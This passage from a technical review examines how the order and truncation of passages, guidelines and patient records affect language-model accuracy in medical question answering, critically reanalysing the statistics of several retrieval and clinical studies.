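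The lack of a correct answer evidently doesn't guarantee a strong order effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their song choices fairly evenly over 48 positions, even though choosing a song is a matter of taste. Humans showed more positional bias than the models.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that models use position to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. This explanation fits the 4 color pairs for which Yin and colleagues found no significant preference, but not the other 8.

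The guideline study is a harder test of the explanation because the choices should not have been close. Two physicians had checked that each sham contained a clearly identifiable error. But in 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the excerpts as equivalent or not meaningfully different. The explanation still holds if "close" refers to the differences a model detects rather than those that matter clinically.

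That version is hard to disprove because any order effect could count as evidence that the model failed to detect a difference. An independent measure of uncertainty would help, but the models' stated confidence is a poor one. It averaged 0.65 for wrong choices and 0.75 for right ones, and GPT-4o mini reported confidence of at least 0.90 in about three-quarters of its errors. A better test would be to ask the model to identify the differences between the excerpts first, then check whether order still affected its choice when it had found the error.

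### Close calls in medicine

Clinical decisions often have more than one reasonable option. *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* compared a model's medication choices with those of experts, and found only modest agreement among the experts. Earlier steps in a decision also remove the easy comparisons. Gene-filtering software, for instance, discards unlikely variants before anyone ranks the rest, so the remaining candidates may be hard to tell apart.

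Another difficult choice is whether to treat an unruptured brain aneurysm or only monitor it. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude agreed with a specialist team in 71.6% to 80.0% of evaluations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.34 and 0.51. Close calls don't explain all of the disagreement, because ChatGPT consistently recommended treatment more often than the specialists did.

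A model can also have a strong preference when medical authorities disagree. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* used 30 cases in which American and foreign guidelines conflicted, and each of three models chose the American guideline in 27. A preference that strong could outweigh an order effect, though the choice between the guidelines remains open to dispute. None of these three clinical studies measured how order affected the models' choices, so they show where positional bias may be a risk but not how large that risk is.

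### Reasoning models

The three reasoning models that Omar and colleagues tested averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the other 18. With so few reasoning models, the size of the advantage is uncertain, and the paper gives two different p-values for the difference (below 0.001 and 0.054).

The models still favored the first guideline, each choosing it at least 63.8% of the time. With the two orders equally common, each model's accuracy must have been at least 27.6 points higher when the sham guideline came second. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest accuracy, at 78.2%, so it must have rejected at least 92% of the shams that came second and at most about 64% of those that came first.

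More reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias in other tasks either. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Lin and colleagues' long lists but barely reduced its bias toward early candidates. When GPT-OSS-20B graded texts in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), its positional bias fell sharply from low to medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

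## The order of retrieved passages

Retrieval-augmented generation systems usually give the model passages in the order the search ranked them. Changing the position of one useful passage among useless ones can change accuracy by several points. With real search results, reordering the passages hardly changes average accuracy, but it can change many individual answers.

### Where the order comes from

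Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant whether a patient should routinely take a beta-blocker after a heart attack that left the heart's pumping function intact. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) cites this treatment as a standard recommendation that later guidance withdrew or narrowed. The assistant retrieves ten passages. An outdated guideline that recommends the drug ranks first, and the current guideline ranks fifth. The other eight passages discuss heart attacks or beta-blockers but don't answer the question.

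| Step | Effect on the order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The wording affects which passages match best | The doctor, or software that rewrites the question |
| Search | A scoring method ranks the stored passages | The developer who chose the method |
| Reranking (optional) | A second model rescores the top results | The developer who added it |
| Prompt assembly | A template puts the best passage first or last, and may drop the lowest-ranked ones | The programmer, often by keeping a default |
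| Answer | The model reads the passages in the order given | Nobody |

BM25, a long-established search method, scores a passage's relevance by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrieval instead turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. Neither score reflects whether a guideline is still in force, so an old guideline can outrank its replacement just because its wording is closer to the doctor's question.

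The reranker may have its own positional bias if it is a language model that reads all the candidates as one list. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) tests for this by moving the relevant passage through all 20 places in the reranker's input.

### One useful passage among distractors

Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, moved one document containing the answer through every position in a list of 5 or 10. They filled the other positions with random documents or with "hard" distractors that BM25 had ranked as relevant. The table shows how the score on questions people had typed into Google changed when the useful document moved from first to last in a list of five.

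| Model | Random documents | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −1.2% | −12.5% |
| Solar-10.7B | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +2.0% | +6.8% |

Position mattered much more when the other documents looked relevant. Llama-2 did better when the useful document came first, while Mixtral did better when it came last. On a second set of questions, which required facts from more than one document, Llama-2 did best with the useful document in the middle. Developers therefore can't assume that the ends of the list are the best places for important passages.

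These models are old, but *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found a similar effect in GPT-4o. When the model was given one useful passage and two on the same topic that lacked the answer, its accuracy was 50.8% with the useful passage first, 45.1% with it in the middle and 46.8% with it last. The standard deviation over ten runs was about one percentage point.

Other tests found smaller effects. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, placed all the relevant passages at the beginning, middle or end of a list of five, and the share of exactly correct answers was 54.5%, 53.9% and 55.7% respectively. By comparison, adding one distractor to a complete set of relevant passages lowered performance by 13% to 26%, depending on how many facts the question required.

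### Real search results

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested whether these effects persist when a search system supplies the passages. They drew questions from three benchmarks: Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA (trivia) and PopQA (questions about mostly obscure subjects). They used one set of 1,500 questions, 500 from each benchmark, for controlled tests and another for tests with real search results. They searched about 27 million Wikipedia passages with BM25 or a dense retriever called BGE, with and without a reranker. Four models answered the questions: Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers and decided which passages were relevant.

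To measure how misleading an irrelevant passage was, they gave it to a model on its own and told the model to abstain if the passage did not answer the question. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p)$$

They called a passage a hard distractor if this value was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2.

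With the dense retriever and reranker, 65.5% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages, compared with 62.8% without the reranker and 50.5% with BM25 alone. Better search therefore brought in more misleading passages along with more useful ones. With the best search system, the share of questions with a hard distractor was 44.6% for TriviaQA and 76.0% for the other two benchmarks.

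The measurement shows only that Qwen, given one of these passages alone, would probably try to answer from it. It doesn't show that the passages degrade accuracy in more than 60% of the test questions, as the paper's conclusion says, because the same list may also contain a relevant passage that leads the model to the right answer.

Cuconasu and colleagues then arranged the top five passages in five ways. "Ranked" put the best match first, and "reversed" put it last, next to the question. "Random" shuffled the passages. "Best slots" put the highest-ranked passages where the model had made the most use of a relevant passage in the controlled tests, and "safest slots" put them where a hard distractor had done the least harm. The table shows percent accuracy with the dense retriever and reranker.

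| Model | Ranked | Reversed | Random | Best slots | Safest slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

Only one arrangement differed significantly from random order. With ten passages, Qwen with the dense retriever and no reranker scored 71.0% using "best slots" and 68.9% using random order. In more than 50 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three such differences on average.

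Most systems keep the passages in ranked order rather than shuffling them, but this was the worst of the five orders for Qwen. Reversing the list raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points with five passages and 0.8 points with ten. A developer whose system uses a similar model could easily test both orders.

Two other studies with real search results also found small average effects. *Astute RAG* (2024) compared five orderings on four question sets, one of them biomedical, and overall accuracy stayed between 54.5% and 55.7%. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 5 to 100 passages in ranked, reversed and reranked order, and concluded that order has limited impact.

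### Why the average changes so little

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute their result to two effects that cancel out. A model attends more to passages in certain positions, whether those passages are useful or misleading. Both kinds tend to rank near the top, so moving the top-ranked passages to a favored position helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Their controlled tests with Qwen support the first part of this explanation. The table shows Qwen's accuracy with one relevant passage among five, both with only weak distractors and with one hard distractor in third or fifth place.

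| Hard distractor | Relevant 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

The last slot was the best place for the relevant passage. It was also the worst place for the hard distractor, at least when the relevant passage came first or second. In a separate test without a relevant passage, a hard distractor at either end of the list led the model to answer instead of abstaining 36% to 44% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% for one in the middle.

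But based on these figures, the two effects seem to cancel only partly. Moving the relevant passage from third to fifth place gained 3.5 points, while moving the hard distractor the same way lost 1.2 points on average. For the two to cancel, the favored slot would have to hold a hard distractor about three times as often as a relevant passage. The loss could be larger when the list has no relevant passage, which this table doesn't cover.

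Other features of real lists reduce the effect. If several passages contain the answer, at least one is likely to be in a good position under any order, and if none does, reordering can't supply it. Models can also answer from memory. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any passages. The controlled studies exclude the first two cases by including exactly one useful passage or by moving all the useful passages together. They also compare the best position with the worst, whereas rearranging search results puts useful passages in both good and bad positions.

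The small average effect may not apply to medicine, since Cuconasu and colleagues tested only short factual questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts found that only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant. For questions in the style of the US licensing examination, the figure was 15.5%, or two or three passages out of 16. When so few passages are relevant, their positions could matter more than in a list with many.

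### Changed answers behind a stable average

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, looked at individual questions instead of averages. They fixed the document containing the answer in one of five places and rearranged the other four. For Llama-3-8B, reordering led to wrong answers on 50.8% of 1,000 questions when the document containing the answer was first and 85.5% when it was fourth. These figures appear to count a question if any of the tested orders produced a wrong answer, so they may include questions that the model always got wrong. They are also weak evidence of how often a single reordering would do harm.

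A version of the same model trained to ignore irrelevant passages shows how different the two measures can be. Reordering led to wrong answers on 88.9% of questions when the useful document was last, yet shuffling the documents lowered average accuracy on the same benchmark by only 3.8 points. (The two tests used different search systems.)

The results from Cao and colleagues are also consistent with many answers changing with passage order. They scored each question as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of its results over the three orders. A question with the same result under every order scores 1. If a model is right under two orders and wrong under the third, or the reverse, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.47$ and the question scores 0.06. All models averaged above 0.75, but an average of 0.75 would mean that about 27% of questions changed between right and wrong, though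 some of those changes would be due to chance.

A difference that is not significant can still be a sign that many answers changed. In the reordering test by Cuconasu and colleagues, Qwen got 37 more of 1,500 questions right with the passages in random order than in ranked order, which was not a significant difference. As with the reordered *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, the standard deviation of a chance difference is the square root of the number of changed answers, so a difference of 37 is within two standard deviations only if more than about 340 answers (23%) changed between right and wrong. This assumes that they tested the three benchmarks together, since testing each separately would make a real difference harder to detect.

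### Reranking

Reranking improves the list of passages, so it can help even when the model has no positional bias. In the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, it raised Qwen's accuracy with five BM25 passages from 51.2% to 59.3%. With the stronger dense retriever, the gain was only half a point in ranked order and 2.3 in reversed order. The reranker had to score 25 passages for every question.

Iratni and colleagues measured the effect of choosing better passages separately from the effect of ordering them. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, selected the passages that a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, used to answer each question, and a classifier estimated how many passages the question needed. Together, these two steps raised exact accuracy by 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks. Putting the most relevant passages last added at most another 0.3 points.

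Ranking passages better doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), reranking raised the share of 1,000 questions with the right passage in the top ten from 46.6% to 60.6%. Accuracy rose much less, from 49.6% to 51.8% on open-ended questions and from 40.0% to 45.4% on closed ones. The model wrongly answered 222 of the 606 questions that had the right passage in the top ten after reranking.

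### Sorting by attention

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, uses the answering model itself to reorder the documents. The model starts an answer, and the program adds up the attention each document receives from the first generated token. The program then moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the list, where a model with a recency bias uses them most. It can repeat this process several times, because a document's starting position also affects how much attention it gets.

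In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the repeated rounds of sorting with one corrected round. They estimated how much attention each position receives regardless of content and removed this from the scores before sorting. The table shows percent accuracy on 600 questions. Each question came with about 28,000 tokens of documents, and one document contained the answer.

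| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One corrected round | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

One round was enough for the first model, and the correction added nothing. The second model has a severe recency bias, and the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. An automated research system ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper. It tuned the correction on the same questions it used to report the results, which should favor the correction and so doesn't weaken the finding that it falls short of five rounds.

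Sorting produced large gains, but both models are old and the documents were synthetic. Five rounds also require sorting and answering five times, and the method, like attention calibration, doesn't work through most hosted services. With real search results, sorting could move a misleading passage to the end because it attracted the model's attention.

### Reading passages in small groups

*A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes BriefContext, a method that divides the passages among several calls to the model. In each call, the model extracts relevant information from a small group of passages or reports that there is none. A final call combines the findings into an answer. Because each group is small, no passage has many others around it.

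An optional check limits the extra calls by comparing the top results from two ranking methods. BriefContext is then used only when the results overlap little, which suggests that the key document may not be near the top. The check flagged 92.6% of cases in which the key document ranked below third place, but only about half of the cases it flagged were correct.

A controlled test of BriefContext used 105 biomedical research questions, with the key document placed in five different positions. With 16 documents, BriefContext raised average accuracy from 52.0% to 58.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 56.4% to 60.0% for Mixtral. With 8 documents, the gains were 6.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 0.8 for Mixtral.

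They also tested BriefContext with real rankings on three sets of medical questions:

| Model | Ordinary retrieval (%) | BriefContext (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 55.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Mixtral | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2 | 72.5 |

The figures for ordinary retrieval come from an earlier benchmark paper, so differences in prompts or search methods may explain part of the gains. In a test with 48 open-ended questions, medical experts preferred BriefContext's answer for 14 and the ordinary retrieval answer for 6, and found no difference for the rest. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

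Splitting the passages into groups can lead to conflicting answers. The two models in the controlled test resolved 74.7% of these conflicts correctly. In one failure, the key document supported a "yes", but another group led to an uncertain answer, and the final call returned the uncertain one.

The paper estimates that the extra instructions add about 10% to costs, but its token counts show a much larger increase. With eight documents, BriefContext used an average of 5,497 input tokens per request, 79% more than the 3,066 for ordinary retrieval, and 35% more output tokens.

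### When the outdated guideline ranks first

In the beta-blocker example, methods that reorder passages by rank can't reliably put the current guideline in the better position. The table shows where each guideline ends up.

| Arrangement | Outdated guideline | Current guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked order | 1st | 5th |
| Reversed order | 10th | 6th |
| Highest-ranked passages alternating between the two ends | 1st | 3rd |

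Each arrangement puts the outdated guideline at one end of the list and the current one closer to the middle. If the model gives more weight to passages at both ends, all three arrangements make it more likely to use the outdated guideline. Shuffling the passages removes this systematic disadvantage for the current guideline but leaves the result to chance.

BriefContext's result would depend on the size of the groups. With groups of five, both guidelines are in the first group, so the conflict appears within a single call. With groups of four, the guidelines are in different groups, and the final call has to choose between two extracted findings, perhaps without their dates. The preliminary check might also skip BriefContext if both ranking methods put the outdated guideline and similar passages at the top.

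An outdated passage can cause errors that have nothing to do with its position. Ahmed and colleagues took medical questions that models had answered correctly without a document, then asked them again with a single outdated document. When not told to trust the document, Llama-3.1-8B got 30% of these questions wrong and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% wrong. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct answers to wrong ones.

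Dates alone did little to help models reject old evidence, but explicitly stating when the evidence stopped applying helped. With such a statement, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A date-aware reranker reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 points, but it helped little when dates were missing and could favor the wrong document when they were wrong.

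The hospital's most direct remedy is to remove the outdated guideline from the document store or label it with the date it was replaced. In the meantime, a tester can check whether order affects the answer by swapping the first and fifth passages, leaving the other eight in place, and asking the question several times in each order.

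## Long patient records and shortened documents

A patient's full record is often longer than a model's context window, so software has to shorten it. Whether the model receives a fact at all can then depend on where it appears in the record. Evidence for subtler effects of position is weaker. One study of whole patient records reports a gap of 22 percentage points between the best and worst parts of the timeline, but chance alone could produce a gap that large.

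### How a record reaches the model

*MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) collected 983 requests that clinicians would make of an AI assistant, such as summarizing a patient's asthma care, and matched them to 276 real records. Each record is a single document that lists notes, test results, prescriptions and other events by date. Clinicians wrote reference answers for 303 of the requests and graded several models' responses to them.

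Fewer than 20% of the records fit into 32,000 tokens, the largest window in the study. Fleming and colleagues therefore kept as much of the latest text in each record as fit and dropped the oldest. This keeps about the last third of a 100,000-token record in a 32,000-token window and the last 2% in a 2,048-token window.

They also tried a method that keeps the whole record. It splits the record into chunks of up to 30,000 tokens. The model answers from the earliest chunk, then revises its answer after each later one. A later chunk can therefore overwrite what the model took from an earlier one, unlike in map-reduce methods such as BriefContext, which process the pieces separately.

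| Model | Text received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Whole record, in chunks | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | Latest 32,768 tokens | 60.1 |
| GPT-4 | Latest 2,048 tokens | 51.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | Latest 2,048 tokens | 35.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | Latest 2,048 tokens | 33.3 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | Latest 2,048 tokens | 31.7 |

GPT-4 gained only 8.3 points from sixteen times as much text, probably because the latest notes answer many of the requests. Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025), in *TIMER*, dated the evidence behind MedAlign's answers and found that 55.3% of the requests concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline. This partly reflects clinical practice, since recent notes summarize earlier ones. But clinicians who write test questions may also avoid reviewing long histories because it is hard work, so the benchmark may understate the harm of losing old notes.

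Cui and colleagues give an example of what shortening a patient's record can remove. A patient with lung cancer responds well to chemotherapy, switches to a targeted drug after a genetic test, develops resistance to it and returns to chemotherapy. If a model receives only the last year of notes, its input could include the chemotherapy but might omit that it had worked before, or that the targeted drug had stopped working.

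A third option is to filter the record first. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, found that removing normal laboratory results generally improved the diagnoses of three models based on Llama 2. Those models were poor at telling normal results from abnormal ones, so the gain may not carry over to current models.

### Accuracy by date in MedAlign

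*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) used MedAlign to test whether models neglect the middle of a patient's record. Basu located the clinicians' reference answers in the records, which gave 366 labeled instances, and scored responses from the six model setups in the table above. He required exact matches for structured values and scored free text by word overlap. He placed each answer on a scale from 0 (the earliest event in the record) to 1 (the latest) and divided the scale into ten bins.

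Accuracy was highest in the third bin, at 59.5% (95% confidence interval 46.3 to 71.0), and lowest in the eighth, at 37.6% (23.2 to 52.5). Basu describes this as a pronounced U-shaped curve, with a 21.9-point gap similar to those in *Lost in the Middle*.

These figures don't form a U, because the best bin is not at either end and the worst is not near the center. Basu defines the middle as 30% to 70% of the timeline, so the best and worst bins are both in what the study calls the edges. Average accuracy was 43.2% in the middle and 45.2% at the edges.

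The middle 80% of the timeline, between the 10th and 90th percentiles, includes the best bin as well as the worst. Basu nevertheless treats this whole range as the trough, and also warns that 67.8% of the answers lie within it.

A more basic problem is that position here means a date in the record, not a place in the prompt. MedAlign records average about 78,000 tokens. Four of the six setups had room for only about the last 3% of such a record, and GPT-4 with the 32,768-token window had room for about 42%. A fact from 20–30% of the way through the timeline would usually be missing from these prompts unless a later note repeated it, yet accuracy was highest for such facts. The curve therefore can't show how well models use different parts of their input.

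The study also compared different questions at different dates instead of moving the same fact, so some bins may contain harder questions. Basu reports that the curve had the same shape for all six setups, but harder questions could also explain this, because every setup answered the same questions and a harder bin would lower every curve in the same place.

### The best bin minus the worst

As in the document tests by Li and colleagues, chance alone creates a gap between the best and worst positions. The two confidence intervals above correspond to standard errors of about 6.3 and 7.5 points, or 6.9 on average. For ten independent, normally distributed values with the same mean, the expected difference between the highest and the lowest is 3.08 standard deviations:

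$$3.08 \times 6.9 \approx 21 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The reported gap of 21.9 points is almost exactly what ten equal bins would produce on average.

Basu gives the gap a confidence interval of 17.7 to 45.2 points. The interval excludes zero, but an interval for this gap nearly always will, because the best bin minus the worst can never be negative. Basu calculated the interval by resampling the questions 5,000 times, apparently choosing a new best and worst bin each time. Resampling adds a second layer of noise about as large as the first. If all ten bins were equal, the resampled gaps would average about $\sqrt{2} \times 21 \approx 30$ points, close to the reported interval's midpoint of 31.

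The data don't show that position is harmless either. If every bin has a standard error of 6.9 points, the difference between the four middle bins and the other six has a standard error of about 4.5. The true accuracy in the middle could then be anywhere from 11 points lower than at the edges to 7 points higher.

### Selecting sentences from the record

In a separate experiment, Basu tested ways to select sentences from the record before the model answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83 questions about 74 patients, and Claude Haiku judged each answer against evidence from the record. Most methods supplied 20 selected sentences and the five most recent events. A sentence counted as a match if it shared at least one word of four or more letters with the reference answer.

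| Text received | Match found (%) | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Record cut to 16,384 tokens | – | 3.6 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 98.8 | 2.4 |
| Dense retrieval (similar meaning) | 94.0 | 2.4 |
| BM25 with reranking | 96.4 | 1.2 |
| Summaries of chunks | – | 14.5 |
| Basu's trained selector | 34.9 | 25.3 |
| The right sentence and five recent events | – | 10.8 |

BM25 nearly always found a matching sentence but led to only two correct answers, while Basu's selector usually missed the matching sentence but led to 21. Basu concludes that selecting text that suits the question matters more than retrieving the right sentence.

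This is partly because a match means very little, since a word like "patient" would be enough. Basu also applied a stricter test, using another model to check whether a selected sentence implied the evidence or was implied by it. BM25 passed this test for 38 questions, but the answering model got none of them right. Even when given the right sentence and little else, it answered only 9 of the 83 questions correctly. Some questions require a summary of several years, which one sentence cannot provide, and a 7-billion-parameter model may also be too weak for the task.

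The selector's advantage may come largely from the grading. Basu had Claude Haiku grade the responses again without the evidence, asking only whether each one gave a specific, direct answer. For the selector, 14 responses passed this second test, and the two gradings agreed on 54 of the 83. If $a$ responses passed both, the 29 disagreements give

$$(21 - a) + (14 - a) = 29, \qquad a = 3.$$

Only 3 of the selector's 21 correct answers were therefore also specific. The same calculation gives 3 for the shortened record and 2 for BM25, so the selector's advantage disappears.

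Basu attributes the disagreements to hedging phrases such as "based on the record". Another possibility is that many of the 18 other responses said the record contained no such information. Under its instructions, the first judge rejects such a response only when the evidence gives a specific answer. A selector that returns mostly irrelevant sentences would make such responses more likely, whereas BM25 returns plausible sentences. Basu found that in 64.2% of BM25's failures, the model gave a plausible answer based on the wrong entry.

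Using fewer sentences also helped, with correct answers rising from 2 to 10 when only BM25's top sentence was used instead of its top 20. Sorting the 20 sentences by date instead of relevance reduced correct answers from 2 to 1, but this is weak evidence about the effect of order because so few answers were correct to begin with.

The shortened record was a poor baseline because Basu dropped the latest events from it. Most MedAlign requests concern recent events, so this probably removed many of the answers. Fleming and colleagues dropped the earliest events instead.

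### Which half of an abstract to keep

Sadanandan and Behzadan, whose option-shuffling results for MedGemma probably contain a grading error, also tested the effect of cutting a text at different points. They used 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, a set of research questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the abstract of a medical paper. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Text kept | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B |
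|---|---|---|
| Full abstract | 45.8 | 38.2 |
| No abstract | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| First half | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| First quarter | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| Middle half | 33.9 | – |
| Last half | 44.5 | – |
| Background only | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| Results only | 41.9 | 40.0 |

The smaller model did almost as well with the last half of the abstract as with the full abstract, and far worse with the first half than with no abstract. These results suggest keeping the end, but Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the model "relies on opening context for orientation" and recommend cutting from the end.

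The contradiction comes from the term "front-truncated". In their tables, it means that the front of the text is kept ("First half of words"). In their discussion, they use it to mean that the front is missing. Their methods section agrees with the tables, since it defines back-truncation as "keeping the final half".

The other rows also support the tables. Results usually come late in an abstract, and the results alone gave 41.9% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for the background. If the halves were mislabeled, the half containing most of the results would have scored 13.8%, which is hard to reconcile with that 41.9%. A developer who followed the written advice would remove the most useful part of each abstract.

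Cutting the abstract changes its content as well as the position of the remaining text, so the difference in accuracy may come entirely from losing the results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MedGemma favors text near the end of its input. When the model received only the results, without the rest of the abstract before them, accuracy was still close to that for the last half. One could test for positional bias by moving the results to the start of the full abstract and keeping everything else.

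It is less clear why half an abstract was worse than none. The model may often have answered "maybe" when the results were missing, which is reasonable but rarely the accepted answer. Cutting the text off mid-sentence may also have lowered the score. A version cut to about half its length at a sentence boundary scored 30.3%, but the paper doesn't state which half was kept.

The best place to cut a document depends on where important content usually appears in that type of document. Case reports usually follow the order of events. In *CUPCase* (2025), a collection of uncommon cases, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B made more accurate diagnoses as they received more of each report, starting with the first 20%, then the first 40%, and so on. The later parts may have helped because they contain more revealing tests, or because the models had more information overall.

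### Reordering a patient's history

A few studies kept all the information and changed only its order. Hager and colleagues gave three models the history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports of 2,400 real patients who each had one of four abdominal diseases. The history always came first, and the other three appeared in all six possible orders.

Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between the best and worst orders. The largest ranges for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on gallbladder inflammation. With 538 pancreatitis cases, chance would produce a range of about 3.5 points if changing the order switched 20% of diagnoses between right and wrong. The 18-point range is far too large to be chance, but the 5.4-point range is less convincing because it is the largest of that model's ranges across four diseases. The best order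 also differed by disease, so a hospital could not have chosen one order that suited every patient. All three models are now old.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 simulated conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models assigned an urgency level after the first four turns, which contained the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points. Removing the complaint changed the models' agreement with the correct levels throughout the conversation, while removing later turns had little effect. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the complaint.

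This anchoring seems to depend on the complaint's content rather than its position at the start. When Srirag and colleagues moved those four turns to the end, agreement returned to normal once the models had the whole conversation. That is an average, so individual patients' levels may still have changed. Shuffling the turns did affect agreement even after the models had the whole conversation, but a shuffled conversation may also be harder to follow.

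Order can have a larger effect if the model chooses when to stop gathering evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the same evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final diagnostic outcomes, depending on the model. Many changed because the model settled on a diagnosis before it had received all the evidence. In pairs of runs where the model received all the reordered evidence, 6.2% to 20.6% of outcomes differed, excluding one model that usually stopped early. Some of those differences may be due to chance.

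A similar problem affects a result from *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), in which a model made a new diagnosis after each fact about a patient. Over the first six diagnoses in each of 100 cases, average accuracy was 70.3% with the facts in one order and 44.3% with the same facts reversed. But after two or three facts, the model had different information in the two orders, so the comparison mostly measures how early the useful facts arrived.

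Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, swapped the two halves of notes about children with suspected appendicitis. They report that several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, became markedly worse at diagnosis. However, they generated the notes from tables of patient data and had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite each version separately after the swap, so the two versions of a note could differ in content as well as order.

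Bateni and Abdolali audited 31 rewritten notes against the original data and found that only 14 were free of errors. If errors in the two versions are independent, both would be error-free for only about 20% of patients. No note had more than two errors, so they may not explain a large fall in accuracy. Still, swapping the halves after the rewriting would have avoided the problem.

Bateni and Abdolali propose using the language model only to extract facts into a fixed table, from which a conventional statistical model estimates the risk of appendicitis. They found this system less sensitive to the swap. The order of information in the note can't affect the final prediction directly, though it can still affect which facts the language model extracts.

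A more direct test of position is to insert a single fact at different points in an otherwise unchanged text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a test for French clinical documents that places a fact, such as a dose of morphine, at the start, middle or end of a text. The model then has to determine whether a given fact is present. The false versions use the same sentence with different details, so a model can't succeed by recognizing the topic. But the 1,500 pairs are spread over five lengths and three positions, and only 15% are kept for testing. That leaves about 15 test pairs per combination of length and position, which is too few to detect any but very large differences.

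### What summaries leave out

Summarizing a record also shortens it, but the reader can't tell from the summary where the gaps are. A developer who simply cuts out part of the record at least knows which dates are missing.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a model that was asked to put the key events of published case reports in chronological order. The order was generally correct, but the model left out several important events. In a case of coronary artery dissection, it omitted treatment with isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug. In another case, it left out dates, such as the hospital admission date, and listed simultaneous events as if they had happened one after another. These observations come from only a few cases, so they can't show how common such omissions are.

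The audit by Bateni and Abdolali gives a rough error rate for a much easier task. Told to preserve every clinical fact in a short note, Llama-3.1-8B made 21 errors in about 620 checks, including ten omissions and seven contradictions. In one note, a missing value became zero, which a doctor could mistake for a real test result. A summary of a long record has to leave out most of the text, so errors of this kind would be harder to notice.

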